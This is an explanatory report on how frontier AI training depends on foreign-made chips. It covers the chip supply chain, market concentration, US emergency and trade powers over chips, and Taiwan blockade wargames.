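# Foreign-made chips as a security and legal dependency for frontier AI training

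## What it means to depend on foreign-made chips

AI developers train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, on specialised processors. American companies design most of these chips, but factories in other countries, mainly Taiwan and South Korea, make most of them. A war, an earthquake or an export ban could therefore cut American developers off from new chips, and someone in the supply chain could in principle tamper with the chips that do arrive. Governments also have legal powers over the chips. Some American powers are available only when the president declares a national emergency, and a chip's foreign origin might give the president a legal basis for controlling AI training inside the United States. Whether it does depends on the wording of the statutes and on what "foreign-made" means for a product that crosses several borders before it is used.

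### Why training takes thousands of chips

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, which start out close to random. During training, the chips take in a batch of text, predict each next fragment of a word (a token), measure the error, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce it. They repeat this with new batches many thousands of times.

A common rule of thumb for training is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with a trillion parameters, all active for every token, would need about 10^26 operations to train on 17 trillion tokens of text. Suppose one chip sustains 10^15 useful operations per second, which is roughly right for a good chip in 2026. One such chip would take about 3,200 years to train the model, so finishing in 90 days would require about 13,000 chips. Real models have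 different parameter and token counts, but any plausible values would still require far more than a handful of chips.

Memory is a separate constraint. Training typically keeps about 16 bytes of working data for each parameter, so the trillion-parameter model occupies about 16 terabytes. A chip with 192 gigabytes of memory holds a little over 1 percent of that, so engineers have to spread the model itself over many chips, which exchange results at every step over very fast links. The chips in effect form one machine, and a developer that receives only half of them has to train a smaller model or take longer.

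### Who does what

A chip designer, such as Nvidia or Google, works out the circuits but usually owns no factory that could make them. It sends the design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. The largest is TSMC of Taiwan. The foundry builds up the circuits on a disc of silicon, and each finished rectangle of circuitry is a processor die. (The foundry in turn depends on machine makers, notably ASML of the Netherlands, the only supplier of the most advanced lithography tools.)

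A processor die needs memory close by before it can be used for training. Memory makers, mainly SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, stack memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packager then joins processor dies and HBM into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version for AI chips is called CoWoS. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn build the packaged chips into servers.

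Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle buy the servers, then house, power and cool them. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from those companies, so a developer may have no contract with the factory that its next model depends on. Google designs its own chips, runs a cloud and trains frontier models, but even Google needs another company's foundry to make the chips.

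### Where is a chip from?

Blackwell is a generation of Nvidia AI chips in wide use in 2026. Nvidia designs them in California. TSMC fabricates each chip's two large processor dies in Taiwan, SK Hynix supplies much of the memory from South Korea, and TSMC packages the parts together. The server around the chip may come from an assembly plant in Mexico. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico are therefore all defensible answers to the question of where the chip was made.

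A chip can be designed and fabricated in the United States and still depend on a foreign factory. In 2025 TSMC began making Blackwell wafers in Arizona, but the dies still needed packaging in Taiwan before they could go into a data center.

For questions of supply, it is sensible to look at where each part of a chip is made. A chip is foreign-made if its processor die, memory or packaging comes from outside the country where it is used, regardless of where its designer is based. By that test, a Blackwell with Korean memory is foreign-made even in Taiwan. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) puts the share of the chips it needs that the United States "fully" manufactures at about 10 percent. The word "fully" fits this test because one missing stage is enough to stop a delivery. The figure covers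 chips of every kind, including those in pacemakers, so it is not an estimate for AI chips.

The same chip can be legally foreign under one statute but not another. An import tariff depends on what crosses the border. A rule about foreign adversaries depends on which country or company the product comes from, and neither Taiwan nor South Korea is an adversary of the United States. Some sanctions powers depend on whether a foreigner has an interest in the property, regardless of where it was made.

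### Two dependencies

Depending on foreign-made chips is a security risk because the supply may stop, as it would in a blockade of Taiwan, or the chips may be compromised. A hidden change to a chip's circuits or built-in software would compromise it, and the buyer might never notice.

Foreign-made chips are a legal dependency because several governments can restrict their production, sale, import or use. Taiwan and South Korea can control what leaves their territory. The Netherlands can control the sale and servicing of ASML's machines. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* explains that American export controls can also cover the "reexport" of an item from one foreign country to another.

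The security and legal dependencies overlap, since an export ban is one way for the supply to stop, but different things protect against them. A large installed base, meaning the AI chips already delivered and usable, lets a developer keep working for a while if supply is interrupted, but it gives no protection against a lawful order about how the owner may use those chips. A factory in Arizona moves one stage of production out of Taiwan's jurisdiction but does not remove any from US jurisdiction. A company can also challenge a ban in court or apply for a licence, neither of which helps when an earthquake stops production.

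### How American emergency powers work

The United States has the most law on this subject, and much of it has the same structure. Goitein (2025) notes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that the Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, and that nearly all the emergency powers the president has come from Congress.

Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, recount that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries presidents often acted in a crisis without Congress's permission, and risked impeachment and personal liability if Congress declined to approve afterwards. In the twentieth century Congress began to grant emergency powers in advance. Between 1916 and the end of 1917 it passed 22 statutes that let the president take control of private property for the war. In the 1930s it extended one of them,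 the Trading with the Enemy Act, to peacetime emergencies. By the 1970s congressional committees had found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years.

The U.S. Congress's *National Emergencies Act* (1976) sets the procedure for activating presidential powers contained in other statutes. It grants no substantive powers itself, including any over chips.

In 1977 Congress passed IEEPA, the main statute delegating emergency power over foreign economic transactions to the president. In May 2019 the president declared a national emergency over foreign threats to the information technology supply chain. Acting under that declaration, the Commerce Department wrote the ICTS rules, which let it restrict technology with links to designated foreign adversaries. A company can challenge a decision under the rules in court.

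Under the 1976 Act, the president must send the declaration to Congress, publish it, and name the statutory provisions he means to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he gives notice that it continues. Either he or Congress can end it sooner, Congress by joint resolution. Each house is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. The Act does not define "national emergency", so the president has wide discretion over when to declare one.

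Congress is a weaker check than this suggests. The original Act let the two houses end an emergency by a resolution that didn't need the president's signature. The Supreme Court later held such resolutions unconstitutional, and Congress switched to a joint resolution, which the president can veto. According to Casey and colleagues, Congress did not try to end an emergency under IEEPA until 2023. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in effect in mid-2026.

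Courts have been the stronger check, though mostly on whether a statute grants the power the president claims. *National Emergency Powers* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) treats disputes over the legality of emergency action as open to judicial review, but in practice judges tend not to question whether there is an emergency. Declaring one lets the president use the powers already in a statute but does not add to them. The clearest recent example is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The president had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under IEEPA. The Court held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The ruling ended those tariffs but left the trade emergency in place, and the president renewed it the following month.

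Goitein, who directs the national security program at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counts 137 statutory provisions that an emergency declaration makes available to a president, on subjects from military deployment to agriculture. She severely criticizes how President Trump has used them and argues that he has repeatedly claimed emergency powers that no statute contains. Other scholars, whom Casey and colleagues cite, regard IEEPA as a useful way for presidents to do quickly what Congress wants anyway. The disagreement is mostly about how often presidents should declare emergencies. It doesn't change the basic rule that a declaration gives a president only the powers found in statutes. Anyone claiming that a president has power over an AI training run must therefore identify the provision that grants it, in addition to showing that chips are an emergency.

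### Powers that need no emergency

Many powers over chips don't require the president to declare a national emergency. Whether a declaration is required depends on the statute's wording. In 2016 the Justice Department resolved a conflict between its 1978 and 1982 opinions about statutes that grant powers in a "national emergency" without stating that the president must declare one. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Emergency Statutes That Do Not Expressly Require a National Emergency Declaration* (2016) concludes that he must, unless Congress has exempted the statute. The opinion leaves open the status of statutes with other triggers, such as a threat to "national security" or the needs of "national defense", which presidents use without declaring an emergency.

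| Law | What the government can do with it | What opens it |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA (1977) | Block or regulate transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad |
| ICTS rules | Restrict information technology with links to foreign adversaries | The 2019 emergency under IEEPA |
| Communications Act, section 606 (1934) | Shut down or take over communications facilities | A presidential proclamation of war, threat of war or, for some facilities, another emergency |
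| Section 232 (1962) | Adjust imports, for instance by tariff | A Commerce Department finding that the imports threaten national security, and the president's agreement |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Put defense contracts first, allocate materials, fund production | A judgment that national defense calls for it |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Require licences for exports and some transfers abroad | A Commerce Department rule or listing |

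Section 232 is the best illustration, because the president used it on chips in January 2026. Under its procedure, the Commerce Department first investigated and found a threat to national security. The president then concurred and ordered a tariff, without an emergency. The administration is also using the Defense Production Act, though on other goods. CBS News reported in October 2026, in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, that the administration would spend $150 million under the Act on gasoline and diesel production.

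The two groups are not fully separate. A declared emergency can relax some of the conditions for spending under the Defense Production Act, and in April 2026 the president made five determinations under that Act based on an energy emergency declared the year before. Export controls have moved from one group to the other. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists six declarations between 1983 and 2001 made only to keep export controls in force while the ordinary statute had lapsed. Congress passed a permanent statute in 2018, but the president was still renewing the last of those emergencies in August 2025.

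By June 2026 the Brennan Center had counted 91 emergency declarations since 1979. Several were based on dependence on foreign suppliers, including those over information technology in 2019 and over power grid equipment and critical minerals in 2020. None of the 91 has semiconductors or AI training in its title. A president who wanted emergency power over training because of where the chips come from would have to declare a new emergency or broaden an existing one, and would also need a statute that covers data centers in the United States.

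## Where AI chips are made and how few firms make them

An AI chip takes about four months to make. In most of the steps, three or fewer companies do nearly all of the world's work. These companies are in different countries, and some would be much harder to replace than others.

### Lithography machines and materials

Production starts with a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across that carries the circuits. For each layer of circuitry, engineers coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist and project a pattern onto it. They then rinse away part of the coating and etch or fill the areas this exposes. A modern processor takes dozens of these rounds.

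The finest layers of a chip need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. An EUV machine produces this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Because glass absorbs the light, the machine steers it with mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses. Only ASML makes these machines. finanzen.at's *The HBM Bottleneck* (2026), a column for investors, puts the growth in ASML's capacity at about 30 percent and says that memory makers need the same machines as foundries.

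A company trying to copy ASML would also have to copy its suppliers, including Zeiss, the German firm that makes the mirrors. ASML worked on EUV for about two decades before chipmakers used it in volume. Nikon and Canon of Japan sell older kinds of lithography machine, which can draw fairly fine patterns if a foundry exposes the same layer several times. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes 7-nanometre chips this way because export controls keep EUV machines out of China. Each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of error.

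In the short run, a monopoly on machines is less dangerous than a monopoly on chips. Machines already in factories keep working as long as someone services them, so the loss of ASML would hold up new factories well before it closed existing ones. Chipmakers also need knowledge that they can't buy from ASML. Samsung and Intel have EUV machines too, but both are behind TSMC. TSMC's annual report for 2025 describes the company's own research on the masks that carry the patterns, the films that protect the masks, and the small errors in lining up each layer with the next.

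Chipmaking materials come largely from Japan. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are the biggest makers of silicon wafers. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and a few other Japanese companies make most of the world's advanced photoresist. Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the insulating film inside the boards on which large processors are mounted. These markets are small compared with the chip market, but switching suppliers can take many months of testing because chipmakers tune each step to the exact chemicals they use.

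### Processor dies

TSMC fabricates nearly all the processor dies in frontier AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that TSMC controls about 90 percent of the world's fabrication at advanced processes, which for the AI chips it studied means the 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre generations. Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the earlier Hopper chips use a version of TSMC's 4-nanometre process, Amazon's Trainium2 uses 5-nanometre, and AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU use 3-nanometre. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* explains that these numbers name generations of technology and don't measure every feature on the chip.

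In 2025 TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips, using a newer process than any of these, and by the third quarter of 2026 that process brought in 8 percent of its wafer revenue. "The most advanced chips" can therefore mean only 2-nanometre chips or include anything up to 7 nanometres, so a market share for them means little unless the range is specified.

The main obstacle for TSMC's rivals is yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*, Samsung's yield at 3 nanometres was between 30 and 40 percent for much of 2025. Samsung could not use its own 3-nanometre processor in its Galaxy S25 phones and instead bought Qualcomm processors made by TSMC. Samsung's yield at 2 nanometres was still below 50 percent in early 2026. Intel expects its newest process, 18A, to reach normal yields only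 in 2027.

Defects lower the yield of AI chips far more than that of phone chips, because AI dies are much larger. Suppose that defects land on the wafer at random and that 90 percent of one-square-centimetre dies have none. One of Blackwell's two dies covers about eight square centimetres, so its chance of having no defects would be 0.9^8, or 43 percent. If only 35 percent of the small dies were free of defects, the chance for the Blackwell die would be 0.35^8, or about 0.02 percent. Real yields are higher, because defects tend to cluster and designers add spare circuits so that they can switch off faulty ones. Still, a foundry with poor yields on phone processors is a long way from being able to replace TSMC as a maker of AI chips.

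SMIC can make about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, most of them reportedly for the Chinese company Huawei. World output at 3 to 5 nanometres is about 280,000 wafers a month, based on an estimate by Epoch AI. China has built many factories for older processes, but the three largest Chinese foundries' combined share of foundry revenue fell from about 9.7 percent in 2022 to 8.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Demand grew fastest for advanced processes, which those factories don't offer.

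A customer can't easily move its design to another foundry either. Engineers lay out a chip for one foundry's process, and moving it means redoing much of the physical design, then making and testing samples, which usually takes more than a year. TSMC's prices reflect this difficulty. Customers kept ordering after it told them to expect increases of 5 to 10 percent on its newest processes from January 2026.

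Even TSMC has found it hard to reproduce its Taiwanese operations abroad. Klingler-Vidra (2026) reports in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* that the company had trouble hiring in Arizona and flew in thousands of workers from Taiwan to train the local ones.

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The memory maker thins the DRAM dies, runs thousands of vertical connections through them, and stacks eight or more on a base die that controls the flow of data. The stack sits millimetres from the processor and can supply it with data many times faster than ordinary memory can. Stacking errors accumulate with each layer. If each of 12 layers is attached correctly 99 percent of the time, only 89 percent of the stacks will have no errors.

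Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). (The total exceeds 100 because of rounding.) A quarter earlier, SK Hynix had 58 percent and the other two had 21 percent each, so Samsung gained 12 points in three months. No foundry has ever gained that much on TSMC in the same time, which suggests that the HBM market is more contestable than the one for advanced logic, at least among the companies already in it.

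HBM makers' market shares depend a good deal on who sells to Nvidia. The Korea Times' *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung* (2026) cites a JPMorgan projection that SK Hynix will supply 54 percent of Nvidia's HBM in 2026, and a Macquarie estimate that Nvidia takes about 65 percent of the HBM SK Hynix ships. Samsung sells more of its HBM to Google, Amazon and AMD, so a stoppage at SK Hynix would hit Nvidia's customers harder than Google's.

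China's CXMT had 9 percent of all DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, behind Samsung's 38, SK Hynix's 29 and Micron's 21, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). It mostly sells ordinary DRAM. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports that CXMT is pursuing a second factory in Beijing that would bring it to around 600,000 wafers a month, not far below Samsung, and that analysts are watching how much of its new funding will go into HBM. If CXMT becomes a fourth large supplier, American buyers would be replacing dependence on an ally with dependence on a company from a designated foreign adversary.

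The newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, HBM4, also depends on foundries because its base die is a logic chip. Samsung makes its own base dies, but SK Hynix gets them from TSMC, so part of a Korean company's memory stack may be made in Taiwan.

### Packaging

An AI processor needs far more connections to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than an ordinary circuit board can hold. Advanced packaging links the processor dies and the HBM through an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring that sits beneath them. The packager places the dies on the interposer, then mounts the assembly on a substrate, a small, stiff circuit board. The name CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, describes this order.

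CoWoS is TSMC's own packaging service, but Tom's Hardware reports that ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States take the overflow, mostly substrate mounting and testing, while TSMC makes the interposers and places the dies itself. Intel and Samsung have comparable packaging methods, but a designer who already buys dies from TSMC finds it simplest to have TSMC package them too. Changing packager means redesigning and retesting the package, and a failed joint can ruin expensive processor dies and HBM stacks.

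TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI, relying on industry trackers, puts it at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware gives about 80,000 for the end of 2025 and a target of around 130,000 for the end of 2026. Nvidia reportedly reserved more than 60 percent of the capacity for both 2025 and 2026.

### Servers

Contract manufacturers then mount the packaged chips on boards with power supplies, network links and cooling, and build the boards into racks. Most of the large manufacturers are Taiwanese, including Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, but many of their factories are in other countries, including Mexico and the United States. Foxconn has estimated its share of AI server assembly at roughly 40 percent.

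Assembly is the easiest step to move. A new plant needs trained workers and a lot of electricity for testing, but no EUV machines and no process that took decades to refine. Liquid-cooled racks have made the work harder, and a sudden loss of Foxconn's plants would delay deliveries. But several competitors already do the same work and could expand within months.

### What AI chips used up in 2025

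Epoch AI estimated that AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90 percent of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic, defined as wafers at 3 to 5 nanometres. It concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on how many AI chips the industry could make that year.

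The measurement has to account for production time. Factories make the processor dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before shipment, and the HBM has to be on hand by then. For chips produced in 2025, Epoch AI therefore counted processor dies from about September 2024 to August 2025, and HBM from about November 2024 to November 2025.

It then estimated the total supply of each component:

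| Component | How Epoch AI estimated world supply | Result for chips produced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | TSMC's revenue from each process, divided by estimated wafer prices, then scaled up because TSMC has about 90 percent of the market | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers |
| HBM | Micron's public estimates of the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, with sales rising through the year | About $31.6 billion |
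| CoWoS | Trackers' estimates of capacity at the end of each year, with steady growth in between | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers |

To calculate demand, Epoch AI started with its own estimates of how many AI chips each company sold. It used the die size, yield and memory capacity of each chip model to work out how many logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and gigabytes of HBM those chips had needed. For Nvidia and AMD, it also counted chips and parts added to inventory. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, it gave each one a range, repeatedly drew random values from those ranges, and reported the median with a 90 percent interval.

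Epoch AI acknowledges that several of its inputs are guesses, because companies report revenue by business segment and don't disclose yields or how many of each chip they sold. It assumed that half of Nvidia's and AMD's unfinished inventory was bare dies and half was nearly complete chips. It left out Google's and Amazon's inventories, so its estimates of their consumption are probably too low.

None of this changes the contrast between 12 percent for logic and about 90 percent for HBM and CoWoS. An error in the number of chips sold would push all three shares in the same direction, and the logic share would have to be too low by a factor of seven to match the others. The shares are weaker evidence of a bottleneck, because AI chips are almost the only products that use HBM and CoWoS, so AI designers would buy nearly all of both even in a glut. Showing a shortage requires other evidence, such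 as buyers reserving capacity far in advance or suppliers expanding as fast as they can, and there was plenty of both in 2025.

The four designers already used over 90 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity, so they could have raised their output by at most about 11 percent without new packaging lines. They used 12 percent of advanced logic capacity. Doubling that to 24 percent would have taken about a seventh of the wafers used by makers of phones and laptops, whom AI companies could have afforded to outbid.

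### Scarce is not the same as concentrated

Building more factories relieves a component shortage, but it increases geographic concentration if the new factories are in the same place as the old ones. TSMC's new CoWoS plants in Chiayi and Tainan will ease the packaging shortage while putting more of the world's CoWoS capacity in Taiwan.

Advanced logic was the least scarce of the three components in 2025, but probably the most dangerous to lose. The world made about eight times as many wafers at 3 to 5 nanometres as AI chips needed, but nearly all of the surplus came from the same TSMC factories as the AI dies, so it would not help if those factories stopped. HBM was much scarcer, but its production is spread a little more widely. SK Hynix and Samsung have their main memory factories in South Korea, while Micron makes its HBM elsewhere.

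During 2026 the shortage shifted from packaging toward logic chips. If TSMC meets its target, its capacity for CoWoS, an advanced packaging process, will have grown by about 60 percent in the year. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that demand for AI servers filled TSMC's 3 and 5 nanometre logic lines in the second quarter. AI companies can still outbid phone makers for wafers, but they can no longer count on spare capacity.

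Memory looks like the tightest component at the end of 2026. Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet and AMD have already reserved 85 percent of the HBM that the industry will make in 2027, according to the finanzen.at column. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia has asked Samsung and SK Hynix for more eight-layer stacks for its new Vera Rubin chips, partly because memory is short. An eight-layer stack needs a third fewer DRAM dies than a twelve-layer one, so buyers can partly work around a shortage by accepting less memory on each chip.

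HBM prices are an imperfect guide to scarcity. Herald Business reports that they were lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier because the older HBM3E was losing value and HBM4 was late, even as ordinary DRAM became much more expensive. The two compete for the same factories, so memory makers have less reason to shift output to HBM when ordinary DRAM pays better. The market research firm Counterpoint expects HBM prices to catch up. It also expects memory to stay scarce because the main new factories won't start producing until 2028, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026).

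### Why the published shares disagree

Articles put TSMC's or Taiwan's share of the chip market anywhere from 38 to 92 percent. These figures can all be right because they measure different things. The market research firm TrendForce ranks foundries by revenue across all manufacturing processes. By its count, TSMC had 69.9 percent of the market in 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026), and 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Counterpoint uses a much wider definition that includes packaging companies and firms such as Texas Instruments that make their own chips, and it puts TSMC's share at 38 percent.

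| Figure | Share of what | Whose share | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | Capacity for logic below 10 nanometres | Taiwan's | 2019 |
| About 90% | Fabrication at advanced processes (Epoch AI) | TSMC's | 2025 |
| 72.5% | Foundry revenue, all processes (The Tribune) | TSMC's | Second quarter of 2026 |
| 69.9% | Foundry revenue, all processes (Evertiq) | TSMC's | 2025 |
| 38% | Revenue of foundries, packagers and other makers of non-memory chips (Tom's Hardware) | TSMC's | 2025 |
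| About 10% | Chips of every kind that the United States needs (White House) | US production, start to finish | Published January 2026 |

TrendForce and Counterpoint agree closely on TSMC's revenue and differ only on the size of the market. TrendForce puts the revenue at $122.5 billion, and Counterpoint's 38 percent of a $320 billion market comes to about $122 billion.

Epoch AI's figure of 90 percent for TSMC's share at the processes AI chips use is consistent with the company's 70 percent share of the whole foundry market. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC got 24 percent of its 2025 wafer revenue from 3-nanometre chips and 36 percent from the 5-nanometre generation, which includes 4-nanometre chips. Applied to TSMC's whole revenue, those percentages come to about $73.5 billion. If that was 90 percent of the world market at those processes, the market was worth about $82 billion. TrendForce's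 total for all foundries is roughly $175 billion, which leaves $93 billion for other processes. TSMC had $49 billion of that, a little over half, which brings its overall share to 70 percent. The calculation is rough because Epoch AI's figure is not strictly a share of revenue. The 70 percent figure is the wrong one to use for AI chips because it includes chips for products such as cars and washing machines, which many other foundries can make.

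The frequently cited 92 percent figure describes capacity in 2019. It comes from an April 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body. The report put 92 percent of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres in Taiwan and the other 8 percent in South Korea. The United States was at zero only because Intel labelled its process 10 nanometres, although it packed transistors about as densely as TSMC's 7-nanometre process. Writers have since rounded the figure to "over 90 percent" and often attributed it to TSMC rather than Taiwan. Klingler-Vidra, for example, credits TSMC with more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips without naming a process or a year.

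In 2019 TSMC made all its most advanced chips in Taiwan, so the company's share of advanced chip production and Taiwan's share were nearly the same. TSMC now also makes 4-nanometre chips in Arizona, so the two shares differ. If TSMC made 90 percent of the world's advanced logic chips, and a tenth of those in Arizona, Taiwan's share would be 81 percent. Taiwan's share is the relevant figure for assessing the risk of a blockade, while TSMC's is the relevant one for concerns about its prices or a flaw in a process that all its factories share.

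The American 10 percent is the share of the country's own demand that it meets with chips made entirely at home. The White House also says that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips, which would put chips made entirely in America for American use at about 2.5 percent of the world total. American factories' share of the world's chipmaking can be larger than that, because a die made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan counts toward American production but not toward the 10 percent. For the same reason, the 10 percent figure could stay where it is for years while new factories open.

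### A concentration index

Economists often sum up a market's structure in a single number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). One squares each company's percentage share and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while five equal companies score 5 × 20², or 2,000. Squaring gives large companies most of the weight, so leaving out the small companies' unknown shares hardly changes the score.

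American antitrust agencies use the index to judge mergers. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and presumes that a merger there is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points. The guidelines date from 2023, under the previous administration, but the chairman of the FTC, which also enforces them, has confirmed that they remain in effect.

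For advanced logic, TSMC's 90 percent contributes 8,100 points by itself. The remaining 10 percent of the market can add at most 100 more, if a single company has all of it. For foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, the five largest companies had 72.5, 5.9, 5.4, 3.9 and 3.2 percent:

72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² + 3.2² ≈ 5,346

The smaller foundries add fewer than 30 points, so the total is about 5,350 to 5,375, roughly three times the threshold. TSMC accounts for 5,256 of those points. On Counterpoint's wider definition of the market, TSMC contributes only 1,444 points, and the total probably stays under 1,800 because many companies share the rest. Depending on the definition, TSMC can look like a near-monopolist or the leader of a fairly competitive industry in the same year. The narrow market is the relevant one for frontier training, because AI developers can't train models on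 chips made for products such as washing machines.

The threshold is a test for mergers, and a high score is not in itself illegal. The index also wasn't designed to measure the risk of losing supply, and HBM shows how far the two can diverge. HBM's three suppliers had shares of 58, 21 and 21 percent in the first quarter of 2026, which gave a score of about 4,250. In the second quarter the shares were 50, 33 and 18 percent, and the score fell to about 3,900. The market became more competitive by the antitrust measure, but it still had only three suppliers.

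But SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so a war on the peninsula or a Korean export rule could stop both at once. If they are counted as one supplier, the index rises from about 6,700 to about 7,200 over the same three months, because Samsung took part of its gain from Micron. Micron is American but has made most of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan.

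## How an interruption would reach a training run

A training run already under way could continue through a halt in chip deliveries, because the chips in data centers would keep working. New chips would also keep arriving for some weeks. The harm would come later, as developers went without the growth in computing capacity they had planned on. How much harm it did would depend on how long the halt lasted, which would in turn depend on its cause.

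### A blockade or invasion of Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. An invasion would put the chip factories in a war zone. A blockade might leave them standing but would cut them off from fuel and customers.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has done the most detailed public work on a blockade of Taiwan, running 26 wargames set in 2028. According to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), the games varied how far each side would escalate, from Chinese coast guard crews boarding merchant ships to missile strikes on American bases in Japan. The games covered 20 weeks in one-week turns. Each turn, the researchers worked out which ships were available, how many got through and how much electricity Taiwan could generate from their cargo, and the players then made decisions for the following week. In all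 five games that let players choose their own level of escalation, naval forces ended up firing on each other, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

Of the CSIS results, the one on electricity matters most for chip factories, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. CSIS first calculated what would happen if no ships got through. Natural gas ran out in about ten days, according to the researchers, as quoted in The Strategist. Coal ran out in week nine, and generation then fell to 20 percent of normal, which is enough only for emergency services, so all manufacturing stops, including chipmaking. With larger fuel stocks and other preparations, Taiwan would still have 80 percent of its electricity in week eight.

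Convoys would also help. In one game, China attacked ships offshore while the United States and Taiwan only escorted convoys. Electricity fell to 35 percent of normal but recovered fully by the end of the 20 weeks, though more than a hundred merchant ships were lost. In a much worse game, China also attacked the power grid and American air bases, and generation met only 24 percent of demand. The outcomes therefore range from a few bad weeks to a collapse, and much of the difference depends on whether China attacks the grid.

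Domino Theory's *How long Taiwan can keep its lights on* presents a more hopeful calculation. An analyst named Chao estimates that, if Taiwan meets its 2027 energy targets, renewables and stored fuel could generate about 90 terawatt-hours over a blockaded year, roughly a third of normal use. He thinks wartime demand could fall by 70 percent, which would bring it roughly in line with supply. But industry uses more than half of Taiwan's electricity, so demand could hardly fall that far unless most factories closed. Chao is therefore more optimistic than CSIS about power for homes and hospitals, but they may not disagree much about chip production.

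Craig Singleton and Mark Montgomery, whose report Fox News describes, expect an "energy quarantine" to halve Taiwan's electricity generation within weeks and force its leaders to choose between hospitals and chipmakers. The government could keep TSMC running at half power if it rationed everyone else severely enough, but probably not at a fifth of normal power.

China might also target chips directly. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, pointed out at the CSIS launch that China could call this a quarantine under its own law and justify it by alleged violations in making or exporting chips. Such a quarantine might let fuel and food in but stop processors from leaving, so the factories would have power but be unable to ship their output.

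Any of these options would be hard to keep limited. Cancian and Heginbotham conclude in *Lights Out?* that any blockade creates pressure to escalate and could lead to a large war. CSIS had earlier simulated an invasion of Taiwan 24 times. *The First Battle of the Next War*, its report on those simulations, found that the United States, Taiwan and Japan usually defeated the invasion, but that Taiwan's economy was devastated. Even an American victory would probably not have kept the chips coming.

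### What the loss estimates assume

The best-known estimates of economic loss come from Bloomberg Economics. Its latest study, which Insurance Journal (2026) carried in February, puts the first-year cost of a US-China war over Taiwan at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 percent of world GDP, and the cost of a year-long blockade at 5.3 percent. American GDP would fall by 6.6 percent in the war and 3.2 percent in the blockade.

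The model is based on Taiwan's share of manufacturing capacity in 2024, which was 62 percent for cutting-edge logic chips and 31 percent for less advanced ones. In the model, industries that use chips lose output in line with their chip supply. In the blockade, production of advanced electronics falls by 60 percent and that of cars and home electronics by 30 percent. In the war, China also halts its own chip exports, and the losses outside China rise to 75 and 65 percent respectively. Trade between the United States and China stops, and financial markets suffer a shock like the one after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

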